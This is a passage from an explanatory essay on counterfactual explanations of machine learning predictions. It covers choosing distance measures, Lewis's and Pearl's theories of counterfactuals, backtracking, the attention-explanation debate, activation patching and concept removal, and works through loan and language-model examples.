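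This reply helps when the tester's purpose supplies a common unit, such as months of waiting or the probability of an error, but often the purpose doesn't supply one. If we want to explain a refusal, for example, that purpose doesn't settle whether a year of employment should count as £8,000 or £12,000 of income, and the verdict in the loan example depends on which figure we use. Speakers in a conversation can also correct each other if they have different similarities in mind, but a tester usually picks the distance without anyone else's input, and a rejected applicant sees only the result.

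The reply is weaker against the second objection. Even if the context settles which distance is right, somebody still has to decide whose context counts, and a bank and a rejected applicant may want different things from the test. I think Kasirzadeh and Smart are right that this is a value judgment and that it should be made explicit. But that doesn't make every verdict arbitrary, because many verdicts are the same under any distance a reasonable person would choose.

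### Repeating the test under several distances

To find out whether a verdict depends on the choice of distance, a tester can repeat the test with several distances. Before running the network, the tester lists the distances that would suit the purpose and notes a reason for each. The tester then finds the closest cases under each distance and compares the predictions. If the verdict is the same under every distance, the tester can report it without specifying a distance. If the verdicts differ, the tester should say so and, if possible, state where the verdict changes. This extends van Fraassen's method from ties between worlds to differences in verdict between distances.

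Here is the check for the loan application. It includes the two sets of raw units for comparison, although a tester should normally leave them off the list:

| Distance | One year counts as | Closest case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$, thousands of pounds and years | £1,000 | (60, 2) | Approve |
| $L_1$, thousands of pounds and months | £12,000 | (70, 1) | Refuse |
| $L_1$ divided by MAD (25 and 0.5) | £50,000 | (70, 1) | Refuse |
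| Gower, ranges of 200 and 10 | £20,000 | (70, 1) | Refuse |
| Gower, ranges of 200 and 40 | £5,000 | (60, 2) | Approve |
| Number of changed features | No fixed rate | Many tied cases | Mixed |

The two Gower rows could come from the same bank's data. If nobody in the data has worked for more than 10 years, the closest case is (70, 1). Adding one applicant with 40 years of employment makes (60, 2) the closest case and reverses the verdict. If we instead measure distance by the number of changed features, any income of 70 or more ties with any longer period of employment. The tied cases include (70, 1), which the network refuses, and (80, 1), which it approves, so we can say only that the network might have approved the loan.

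The tester should report that the refusal depended on the factor if a year of employment counts for less than £10,000 of income, and otherwise did not. This is more useful than a list of verdicts because readers can apply their own exchange rate between employment and income. The tester can also split the factor in two. If the applicant had not had under 2 years of employment, the closest case would have been (60, 2), and the network would have approved the loan. If the income had not been under 70, the closest case would have been (70, 1), and the network would still have refused it. The first answer holds under every distance in the table. The second holds under all except the number of changed features, which leaves the answer open because it treats incomes of 70 and 80 as equally close.

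Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran a check of this kind on a finding about language models. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to predict from a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it would cost more than $1.5 million. They then asked the model to alter the house so that its own prediction would change. Since there were only 1,600 possible houses, they could run the model on all of them and find the closest house that really did change its prediction. They repeated the experiment under four distances, and measured how far the model's valid answers overshot that house, as a percentage of the largest distance in the dataset:

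| Distance | Valid answers | Overshoot | Valid answers when asked for the smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 100% | 13.9% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| $L_1$ divided by MAD | 100% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| $L_2$ adjusted for spread | 100% | 10.3% | 11.9% | 0.01% |
| Cosine distance between text embeddings | 100% | 58.5% | 11.9% | 12.8% |

Under every distance, the model made far larger changes than necessary when it was free to choose, and usually made too small a change when asked for the smallest one. The check supports the general conclusion of Mayne and colleagues but gives much less support to any single figure, since the average overshoot when the model was free to choose could be 10% or 58%, depending on the distance. Results for particular houses can also change while the average stays the same, so anyone who wants to explain one prediction has to run the check on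 that prediction.

In the experiment with law students, one result was the same under all three distances that Wachter and colleagues used. Two of the five students were Black, and the closest case with an average predicted grade always changed their race entry to white. The suggested grades and exam scores varied widely with the distance, but the choice of distance did not affect this evidence that the network used race.

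Agreement between distances is less informative when they are similar. Three distances that all divide by some measure of spread may agree because they share an assumption, so the list should include at least one that weighs the features on other grounds, such as the effort needed to change them. Every distance in the loan table also allows employment to increase while income stays the same. An applicant who had worked for another year might well have had a pay rise, and no choice of weights in the table would represent that.

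## When changing one feature should change others

Some features depend on others, as pay depends on experience, and a distance does not determine which of them should change together. Suppose a card company sets each customer's credit limit at half their income. A bank's network approves a loan when income plus credit limit, both in thousands of pounds, is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and a limit of 30 scores 90, so the network refuses the loan. Would it have approved the loan if her income had been 68? If the tester changes her income and leaves her limit at 30, the score is 98 and the network still refuses. But with that income, the card company would have set her limit at 34, so the score would be 102 and the network would approve.

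Under any distance that grows with each additional change, changing the limit as well as income puts a case further from the actual one. By the $L_1$ distance, for example, (68, 30) is 8 away from the actual case and (68, 34) is 12 away. A tester who wants to use (68, 34) therefore has to justify it by how the limit depends on income.

### Structural causal models and intervention

A *structural causal model* represents such dependences as equations. As Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes it, the model has background variables, whose values come from outside, and other variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. For the loan, the equations could be:

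$$\text{income} := u_1 \qquad \text{limit} := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{income} + u_2 \qquad \text{score} := \text{income} + \text{limit}$$

The background variable $u_1$ stands for whatever determines the applicant's income, and $u_2$ is any personal adjustment the card company makes to her limit, which in her case is 0. The sign := gives the equations a direction, since the company calculates the limit from the income and not the reverse.

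An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally determine it. In the model, we delete the variable's own equation, put the chosen value in its place and keep all the other equations. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. Intervene to make the "if" clause true.
3. Recompute the other variables from the remaining equations.

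For our applicant, the background conditions are $u_1=60$ and $u_2=0$. Setting her income to 68 gives a limit of 34 and a score of 102, so the network would have approved the loan.

The first step matters when people differ in ways that the "if" clause does not mention. Suppose another customer also earns 60 but has a limit of 32, so her adjustment is 2 and her score is 92. If her income had been 66, her limit would have been 33 + 2 = 35, and the network would have approved her with a score of 101. A tester who skipped the first step would give her the standard limit of 33, get a score of 99 and wrongly conclude that the network would have rejected her. When the evidence fits several background conditions, as it often does, Pearl assigns them probabilities, and the three steps give the probability that the outcome would have been different.

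Now suppose the applicant's limit had been 35. Intervening on the limit deletes the equation that ties it to income, so her income stays at 60, her score is 95 and the network refuses. This is what would happen if the card company raised her limit as a favour. Intervening on a variable affects only what depends on it, directly or through other variables, and never what it depends on.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, states the general rule that we should hold fixed whatever the "if" clause does not causally influence. For example, when we work out what would have happened if someone had jumped from a ledge with no safety net below, we assume there is still no net, even if they would have jumped only with one there. The same rule covers the coin and the hat, the two examples that troubled Lewis.

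### Similar worlds and causal equations

Lewis and Pearl both look for the smallest change that makes the "if" clause true, but Lewis compares complete worlds and Pearl changes equations. Markus explains in *Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals* that Lewis kept causal notions out of his theory of counterfactuals to avoid circularity, because he wanted to use counterfactuals to explain causation. Pearl instead takes the causal equations as given and derives the counterfactuals from them.

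This makes Nixon's button an easy case. An intervention that presses the button leaves the equations for the wire and the missiles unchanged, so there is a nuclear war. Fine's more similar world, in which the signal fails, needs a second change that the "if" clause does not require. Pearl considers this an improvement on Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'". But somebody has to supply the equations, and the theory doesn't explain what makes an equation causal. That gap is serious for a philosopher who wants to know what causation is, but less so for a tester who can look up the card company's rule.

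Pearl also tried to express his approach in Lewis's terms. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025), he and David Galles measured how similar two worlds are by the number of interventions needed to turn one into the other. One intervention, on income, turns the actual case into (68, 34). Reaching (68, 30) takes two interventions, because we also have to stop the limit from rising. By this measure (68, 34) is closer to the actual case, although it differs from it in more features.

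But counting interventions does not always select the case that Pearl's three steps produce. If the limit had been 35, the case could have been (60, 35), which takes one intervention on the limit, or (70, 35), which takes one intervention on income. The two cases tie, and the network refuses one and approves the other. Pearl's procedure avoids the tie because it sets the feature mentioned in the "if" clause, which here is the limit.

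Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that every causal model without feedback corresponds to a Lewis-style ordering of worlds that makes the same counterfactuals true, but only some of Lewis's orderings correspond to a causal model. This qualifies Galles and Pearl's claim that causal models without feedback add no restrictions to counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern's example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If either is enough to start a fire, the closest world without the match still has the fire. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the closest world without the match has no fire. The facts are the same in both versions, and only the equation for the fire determines which world is closest.

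Some causal models with feedback don't match any Lewis-style ordering, even when their equations always have exactly one solution. Halpern found a counterfactual principle that holds for every such ordering but fails in some of these models. Testers should therefore be careful with features that influence each other, such as how much someone borrows and their credit rating.

Lewis's and Pearl's theories also differ on "if" clauses that contain an "or". Lewis's condition applies to any clause, but an intervention must set a variable to a definite value, so structural counterfactuals exclude clauses such as "had X been $x_1$ or $x_2$". Pearl acknowledges this in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* and proposes an extension that shifts probability between possible worlds. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a simpler rule, under which the counterfactual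 is true if at least one value that fits the clause leads to the stated result. They admit that this has odd consequences. If $Y$ always equals $X$, and $X$ is 0 but could be 1 or 2, the rule implies both that $Y$ would have been 1 if $X$ had not been 0 and that $Y$ would have been 2.

This limits counterfactual tests, because a factor can usually be absent in several ways. A tester can overcome this limitation by combining the two theories. Suppose the factor is an income under 70. The tester uses a distance to select 70 as the closest income that lacks the factor, then uses the equations to calculate a limit of 35 and a score of 105. The refusal therefore depends on the factor.

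Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues don't use interventions. In their models, a state consists of a set of causal rules and a set of facts that obey them. State $S'$ is at least as similar to the actual state as $S''$ if it keeps every actual rule that $S''$ keeps, and differs from the actual facts only where $S''$ also differs. For example, a video game character jumps if the player presses a certain key, and nobody is pressing it. If the player had pressed the key, the character might have jumped, or the rule might have been different and the character might have stayed still. The state with the jump keeps more rules and the state without it keeps more facts, so neither is closer to the actual state. To conclude that the character *would* have jumped, we have to add to the "if" clause that the rule stays the same.

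Likewise, if the loan applicant's income had been 68, the company might have kept its rule, and the network would have approved her, or her limit might have stayed at 30, and the network would have refused her. This ordering does not settle whether to keep the rule or the limit, so the tester has to state the choice in the "if" clause. Lewis would not have accepted this ordering, since he required any two worlds to be comparable.

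Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues use this ordering to recover Halpern's definition of an *actual cause*, which roughly counts something as a cause if the outcome depends on it when certain other facts stay as they were. Halpern uses interventions to keep those facts in place. The new version uses "might" instead, which works because some of the closest states break a rule but preserve a fact. The proof covers models with yes/no variables and no feedback, and it holds the background variables at their actual values. So we can define actual causes without interventions, but the definition still relies on causal rules and therefore doesn't achieve Lewis's aim of explaining causation in non-causal terms.

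### Reasoning from effects to causes

We can also answer the question about a limit of 35 by reasoning back to the applicant's income. The card company sets limits at half of income, so an applicant with a limit of 35 must have had an income of 70. Her score would then have been 105, and the network would have approved the loan. This is the back-tracking that Lewis ruled out for causal questions. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) defend it for some other questions and give it a mathematical form.

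If the equations and the background conditions together determine everything, nothing can differ unless one of them changes. An intervention overrides an equation and keeps the background conditions, whereas a *backtracking counterfactual* changes the background conditions and keeps all the equations.

One argument for allowing backtracking is that people do it. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. This suggests that people understand counterfactual questions about causes differently from those about effects.

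A better argument is that people who ask for an explanation sometimes want a diagnosis. A loan applicant may want to know what would most likely have been different about her if the bank had approved the loan. An answer that keeps all the equations describes a person who could exist, whose income and limit match.

Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge than intervening. Suppose we know that everybody's limit is half of their income, but not why. The card company may look at income, or it may look only at job grade, which also determines income. If we intervene to raise the applicant's income to 68, her limit becomes 34 if the company looks at income, but stays at 30 if it looks at job grade. Backtracking gives a limit of 34 either way, because if job grade determines both, an income of 68 would have meant a higher grade. Since the result is the same, backtracking can't help us find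 out which explanation is right. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models always agree on backtracking counterfactuals if their background conditions lead to the same values, even if their causal arrows point in different directions.

Backtracking often has no unique answer. If the card company sometimes adjusts limits, the applicant's limit could have been 35 for several reasons:

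| Income | Adjustment | Limit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 35 | 95 | Refuse |
| 65 | 2.5 | 35 | 100 | Approve |
| 70 | 0 | 35 | 105 | Approve |

To choose between them, von Kügelgen and colleagues assign a probability to each set of altered background conditions, and suggest basing it on the distance from the actual ones. For example, we can divide each change by how much that quantity usually varies, and minimize the sum of the squares. If income and adjustments vary equally, the closest combination is an income of 62 and an adjustment of 4, and the network refuses with a score of 97. If income varies three times as much, the closest combination is an income of about 66.9 and an adjustment of about 1.5, and the network approves with a score of about 101.9. The verdict switches when income varies twice as much as the adjustments, so it depends on how we measure distance,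 which we didn't need to do for the intervention on the limit.

Backtracking sometimes gives no answer. If the card company never adjusts limits, for example, no background conditions lead to an income of 68 and a limit of 30. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined theory that also permits interventions, so that every "if" clause can come true.

Backtracking can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause, which is the strongest reason to avoid it in a test. Halpern and Pass use the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's throw does nothing. If we allow backtracking, however, the closest case in which Billy does not throw may be one in which Suzy does not throw either. The bottle then stays whole, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass can prevent this by adding the actual background conditions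 to the "if" clause. They can also fix only some of the earlier variables, to allow some backtracking.

The same danger arises with networks. Suppose a network doesn't use the credit limit and approves anyone who earns at least 70. If we backtrack, we can say that it would have approved our applicant if her limit had been 35, because her income would then have been 70. The counterfactual is true on that reading, but we would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the limit.

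### Claims about the model and claims about the world

The bank's network adds income and limit. Consider two other networks that also approve scores of at least 100. One multiplies income by 1.5 and ignores the limit, and the other multiplies the limit by 3 and ignores income. As long as every limit is half of income, all three give every applicant the same score. They differ only on applications that break the rule:

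| Application (income, limit) | Income + limit | 1.5 × income | 3 × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (68, 30) | 98, refuse | 102, approve | 90, refuse |
| (68, 34) | 102, approve | 102, approve | 102, approve |
| (60, 35) | 95, refuse | 90, refuse | 105, approve |
| (70, 35) | 105, approve | 105, approve | 105, approve |

To find out which entries a network uses, a tester has to run applications like (68, 30) and (60, 35), even if they describe nobody. But if the question is whether the bank would have approved this woman if she had earned 68, the tester should run (68, 34), whichever of the three networks the bank has. "The refusal depended on her income being below 68" is false if it means how the bank's network responds to the income entry with the limit held at 30, but true if it means the applicant's prospects in a world where limits rise with income.

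If every limit in the training data was half of the applicant's income, the data gave no reason to prefer any of these three networks. Retraining could then change the decision on (68, 30) without affecting any real applicant.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, similarly distinguishes knowing which inputs caused a model's output from knowing how income and postcode influence each other in society, and from knowing what a particular person can change. Baron is concerned with the model, which a tester can run on new inputs. To work out effects in the world, the tester needs causal equations, and Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, note that data almost never determine these. For example, income and credit limits would look the same in the bank's records whether the card company looked at income or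 at job grade.

Someone who wants advice needs the claim about the world. A search that holds the limit at 30 would give 70 as the income our applicant needs, but she needs only about 66.7, because her limit would rise with her income to about 33.3. In other cases the advice from such a search could fail, for example if earning more meant moving to an area that the network scores lower. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that this kind of advice calls for interventions rather than backtracking, since the applicant wants to know what will follow from a change she makes.

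A test for discrimination may need to hold some features fixed and let others change in response. In an example from Halpern and Pass, gender affects a loan decision through salary and also through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone might think it legitimate for the lender to consider salary but not perceived reliability. To isolate the effect through salary, the tester changes gender, lets salary change in response and holds perceived reliability at its actual value. To isolate the effect through perceived reliability, the tester holds salary fixed instead. Deciding which effects are legitimate requires a moral or legal judgment that can't be derived from the equations.

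Even for claims about the model alone, a single changed input may explain very little. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) imagine that a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan at an income of $32,000 but would have approved it at $35,000. This doesn't tell him whether a smaller rise would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA, or how important income is compared with his age and education. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they argue that a satisfactory explanation also needs an equation that relates the inputs to the prediction and stays at least approximately true when we intervene on the inputs. The three loan networks support their argument, because if we learn only that the bank would have approved the application (70, 30), we can't tell whether its network adds income and limit or ignores the limit.

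Baron is less pessimistic. He holds that someone who correctly identifies one cause of an output partly understands it, while full understanding requires identifying all the causes and no mistaken ones. He argues that the usual counterfactual explanations can provide causal understanding but do not reliably provide full understanding. This seems the fairer assessment, because a true answer about one factor is still informative when the equation is unknown. It also sets a lower standard for explanations, since Baron applies only Woodward's account of causation, not Woodward's further requirement of a general equation.

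White and d'Avila Garcez recommend a method called CLEAR, which fits an equation to a network's predictions for inputs near the one in question. In one example, a network gives a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's entry to "married" raises this to 57%, but the equation estimates 61%. The method also assumes that each input can change independently, so the equation describes how the network responds to the entry, not how marriage would affect anyone's income. To test a particular change, a tester should therefore run the network, and can use the equation to decide which other changes to try.

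## Testing factors inside the network

Besides changing the input, a tester can stop the computation partway, change an activation and let the rest of the network continue. The cases are then settings of the network's internal activations, and Lewis's condition applies to them just as it does to inputs.

Changing activations directly spares the tester from having to photograph the dog without its owner or rewrite a review, and it can show which part of the computation a prediction relies on. But an activation is only a number, without a known meaning like that of the income entry in a loan application, so the tester has to work out which activations correspond to the factor. Earlier layers can also produce only some of the possible activation settings, so a direct change may put the network into a state that no input would cause.

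### Five kinds of case

Jourdan and colleagues list five sets of cases to choose from. Suppose a network predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and it predicts "nurse" for a woman. We can use each set to answer a different question about this prediction. In the table, *attention weights* control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text, and the *final embedding* is the list of numbers that the last part of the network uses to make its prediction.

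| Cases | Question |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Would the network have predicted "nurse" if the text had said "he" instead of "she"? |
| Attention weights | Would it have predicted "nurse" if it had given "she" less weight? |
| Settings of an intermediate layer | Would it have predicted "nurse" if the units that respond to "she" had taken the values they take for "he"? |
| Settings of the final layer of an attention model | Could training have produced a network that makes the same predictions but gives "she" little weight? |
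| Dimensions of the final embedding | Would it have predicted "nurse" without the information about gender in its summary? |

The fourth question differs from the others because it concerns what training could have produced, rather than what this network would have predicted. Jourdan and colleagues describe these cases as "parameter settings". Parameters are the weights that training fixes, so changing them gives a different network.

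### Forced activations and small miracles

When a tester overwrites an activation, the input and the earlier layers stay as they were. One unit takes a value that its weights do not produce, and the later layers compute the prediction as usual. In Pearl's terms, the tester intervenes on the unit. This closely resembles the small miracle that makes Nixon press the button. The order of the layers corresponds to time, and the unit's rule corresponds to the law that the miracle breaks.

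Lewis's miracle leads to an ordinary event, such as someone pressing a button, but a forced activation can give the later layers a combination of numbers they have never received. They will still compute a prediction from it, but training adjusted them only for combinations that the earlier layers produce. Lewis also wanted the miracle to be as small as possible, whereas most of the methods below insert a fixed replacement value without looking for the smallest change that removes the factor.

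### The dispute about attention

In 2019 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a prediction, and much of the disagreement was about which cases to allow. The networks in question read a text of $T$ words and compute a list of activations $h_t$ for each word. They give each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and predict from the weighted average

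$$h=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t$$

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if those words were the reason, different weights should lead to a different prediction. They kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights for one text at a time. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 when most of the weight was on other words, such as "was". Shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

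A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for each word in "what a waste" correspond to a score, and the network calls the review negative if the weighted average is below −2:

| Network | Scores for "what", "a", "waste" | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each word separately | 0, 0, −5 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| Combines each word with its neighbours | −4.2, −3.8, −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.1 |

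In the second network, the activations for "what" already contain information about "waste", so which of them gets the weight hardly affects the prediction. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace also found that, on sentences from film reviews, attention weights in networks that combine neighbouring words had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with a separate measure of each word's importance, compared with about 0.7 in simpler networks that do not combine them.

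Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had allowed too many alternative sets of weights. The component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the network. If a researcher can instead choose new weights separately for each text, many combinations should give the same result, because an average film review has 179 weights and only one prediction. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

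They therefore accepted only alternatives that a single trained network produces for all texts. They trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded to some extent, but its weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that reads every word separately, and measured how well it learned the task. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right:

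| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights were much less useful than the originals, so the original weights carry information about which words matter. But the original network's prediction might not depend on them even so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that networks with equal weights did almost as well as networks with learned weights on two other tasks that involved sorting news articles, and they concluded that those tasks could not settle the dispute.

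*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises two problems with the second network. This network has to repeat the first network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards similar attention weights. Researchers also cannot tell whether very different weights are a misleading explanation or a second good one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the text.

Neither experiment applies Lewis's condition. Jain and Wallace looked for the most distant weights that leave the prediction unchanged, but Lewis's condition concerns the closest weights that lack the factor. If the factor is "more than half of the weight is on 'waste'", the tester should lower that weight to one half, share the difference among the other words as the distance requires, and see what the network predicts. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second network has different parameters, so it can't show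 what the first one would have predicted. Their results are relevant to the separate, reasonable question of whether training could easily have led to different attention.

The caution about attention weights still applies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. In cases where the model most strongly favoured the forbidden word, the average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model followed the instruction and 0.011 when it didn't. Attention weights determine how much information the network takes from each position, but not what information it takes or how it uses that information.

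### Activation patching

Researchers now more often replace activations than attention weights. The most common method is *activation patching*, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates with the choice between "is" and "are". After "The manager" a language model should continue with "is", and after "The managers" with "are". To test whether a particular unit matters for this choice, the tester does the following:

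1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the unit's activation.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but replace the unit's activation with the one from step 1.
4. Compare the difference in scores with the one from step 2.

The *indirect effect* of the unit is the change between steps 2 and 4. Suppose the unit's activation is 9 for "The manager" and 11 for "The managers", and the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals $2(a-10)$, where $a$ is the activation. The difference is −2 for "The manager", so the model predicts "is". With the activation from "The managers", the difference becomes 2, so the model predicts "are". The indirect effect is 4, and the original prediction depends on the unit being in its singular state. A unit with an indirect effect of 1 would have moved the difference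 from −2 to −1, and the model would still have predicted "is". Papers often report only the size of the effect, which isn't enough to tell whether the prediction would have changed.

The tester could also replace the activation with zero, or with its average over many texts. In this example, the choice of replacement determines the verdict:

| Replacement for the activation of 9 | New activation | "Are" minus "is" | Prediction |
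|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | −2 | Is |
| Zero | 0 | −20 | Is |
| Average, half of the subjects singular | 10 | 0 | Tie |
| Average, 70% of the subjects singular | 9.6 | −0.8 | Is |
| Activation from "The managers" | 11 | 2 | Are |

Zero is far outside this unit's usual range and acts as an extreme singular, even though it looks like a neutral value. If the tester sets the unit to zero on "The managers", the prediction changes from "are" to "is". A tester who uses zeros would conclude that "are" depends on the unit and "is" does not, although the unit plays the same role in both sentences. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider replacement by zero unprincipled unless zero is the unit's default value. Zero is the default in a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that translates activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text.

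Substituting an average activation removes information about whether the subject is singular, much as pasting in pixels from other photographs removes information about the dog's owner. It does not make the subject plural, and the result depends on which texts the tester averages over. The activation from "The managers" is best for testing whether the prediction depends on the subject being singular, because it comes from a sentence that has a plural subject but otherwise differs little from the original.

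If the prediction stays the same, the tester can't conclude that the unit was idle, since other units may have supplied the same information.

### States that no input produces

Averages can cause a further problem when several units jointly represent something. Suppose two neurons represent the month in a date with the values $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ is 0 in January and grows by 30 degrees a month. The twelve months then lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). If every month is equally common, the average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, and no date gives the two neurons those values.

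The later layers may respond to this state arbitrarily. For example, suppose a later unit computes $\max(0,\,1-|a|-|b|)$. On the circle, $|a|+|b|$ is never below 1, so the unit outputs 0 for every month. The weights connecting it to the prediction therefore have no effect on real dates, and training may leave them uncorrected. At the centre, the unit outputs 1. If the prediction then changes, these weights may be the cause, in which case the change is not evidence that the prediction depended on the month.

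Using another input's activations avoids the problem only if the tester replaces both neurons together. If both values come from July, the two neurons are in a state that they enter every July. But if the tester starts from January and takes only the first neuron's value from April, the result is (0, 0) again. Even when both values come from July, other neurons may still carry information about January, so the layer as a whole can be in a state that no date produces.

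Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, proposes *coherent counterfactual ablations* to keep the network in states that it can reach. Instead of overwriting the chosen neurons, Bleher changes the input in small steps so that their activations fall to zero at equal rates, and lets the network recompute everything else. If $J$ is the matrix that gives the rate at which each chosen activation responds to each input number, and $u$ is the desired change in the activations, the input moves in the direction

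$$v=J^{+}u$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. This is the smallest movement of the input that produces the desired change, or comes as near to it as possible.

Consider a network with inputs $x$ and $y$ and three neurons, $a=\max(0,x)$, $b=\max(0,x+y)$ and $c=\max(0,y)$. At the input (2, 3), their values are 2, 5 and 3. Setting $a$ to zero directly gives 0, 5 and 3. No input can produce these values, because if $a$ is 0 and $c$ is 3, then $x$ is at most 0 and $y$ is 3, so $b$ is at most 3. Bleher's method instead moves the input from (2, 3) to (0, 3), which changes the neurons' values to 0, 3 and 3.

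Neuron $b$ has also changed, although $a$ does not influence it. Bleher takes such joint changes as evidence that neurons represent a common feature, which is reasonable here because $a$ and $b$ both respond to $x$. But they are not evidence of causal dependence. Suppose the last layer accepts when $b$ is at least 4 and ignores $a$ and $c$. Overwriting $a$ alone correctly leaves the prediction unchanged, even though it puts the network in an impossible state. The coherent ablation lowers $b$ to 3 and changes the prediction, so a careless tester would conclude that the network uses $a$.

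The method changes the input and keeps every equation, so it produces backtracking counterfactuals in the sense of von Kügelgen and colleagues, although Bleher describes it as an application of Pearl's three steps. The results have the pattern that Lewis warned about. In a hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, the earliest links to appear ran in both directions between first-layer neurons and the later neuron they feed, as if an effect also caused its own causes.

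The experiments used networks with at most eight internal neurons, and untrained networks produced structures about as large as those from trained ones. The method can also get stuck where a neuron switches on or off, even if a suitable state exists elsewhere. For now, it is more useful as a warning about unrealistic activations than as a replacement for patching. Testers can respond by replacing related neurons together, using values from real inputs.

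### Removing concepts from an embedding

A factor such as gender may be spread over hundreds of activations, so that no single unit is worth replacing. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, describes two methods that first look for larger components. Both start from a matrix $A$ with one row for each text, which contains the text's final embedding, and approximate it as a product:

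$$A\approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a *concept*, a pattern across the numbers of the embedding, and each row of $U$ contains the amount of each concept in one text. The tester removes a concept from all the texts by setting its column in $U$ to zero.

The first method, COCKATIEL, explains a text classifier's predictions. It restricts $U$ and $W$ to non-negative numbers, so concepts can add to an embedding but never subtract from it. To rank the concepts, it multiplies the amount of each one by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how much the output score $Y$ varies. The *total Sobol index* of concept $i$ is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when every multiplier except $M_i$ is held fixed:

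$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. If $Y=3M_1+M_2$, for example, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second an index of 0.1. Finally, to find out what a concept is about, COCKATIEL hides one word or clause at a time and measures how much less of the concept the text then contains. A person still has to name the concept, for example "boring/stupid movie".

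Jourdan tested the ranking on film reviews. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol index weakened the classifier's prediction faster than removing them in random order, so the index picks out concepts that matter to the classifier. A second test used 994 beer reviews with annotations marking the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The concepts that best matched these passages had an average F1 score of 47 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier method. However, Jourdan used the same annotations to choose the best concept for each aspect, which probably makes the match look better than it would be on new reviews.

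The second method, TaCo, aims to remove information about gender from a network that predicts occupations. Jourdan tested it on Bios, a dataset of about 440,000 online biographies with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. TaCo works as follows:

1. Split the final embeddings into 20 concepts.
2. Train a second classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
3. Compute each concept's Sobol index for gender and for occupation.
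4. Remove the concepts that matter most for gender relative to occupation.
5. Train new classifiers on what remains, and compare their accuracy with the original.

For the language model RoBERTa, Jourdan reports these accuracies:

| Version | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts kept | 96% | 86.4% |
| One concept removed | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Four concepts removed | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Trained on texts without explicit gender words | 79.8% | 86% |

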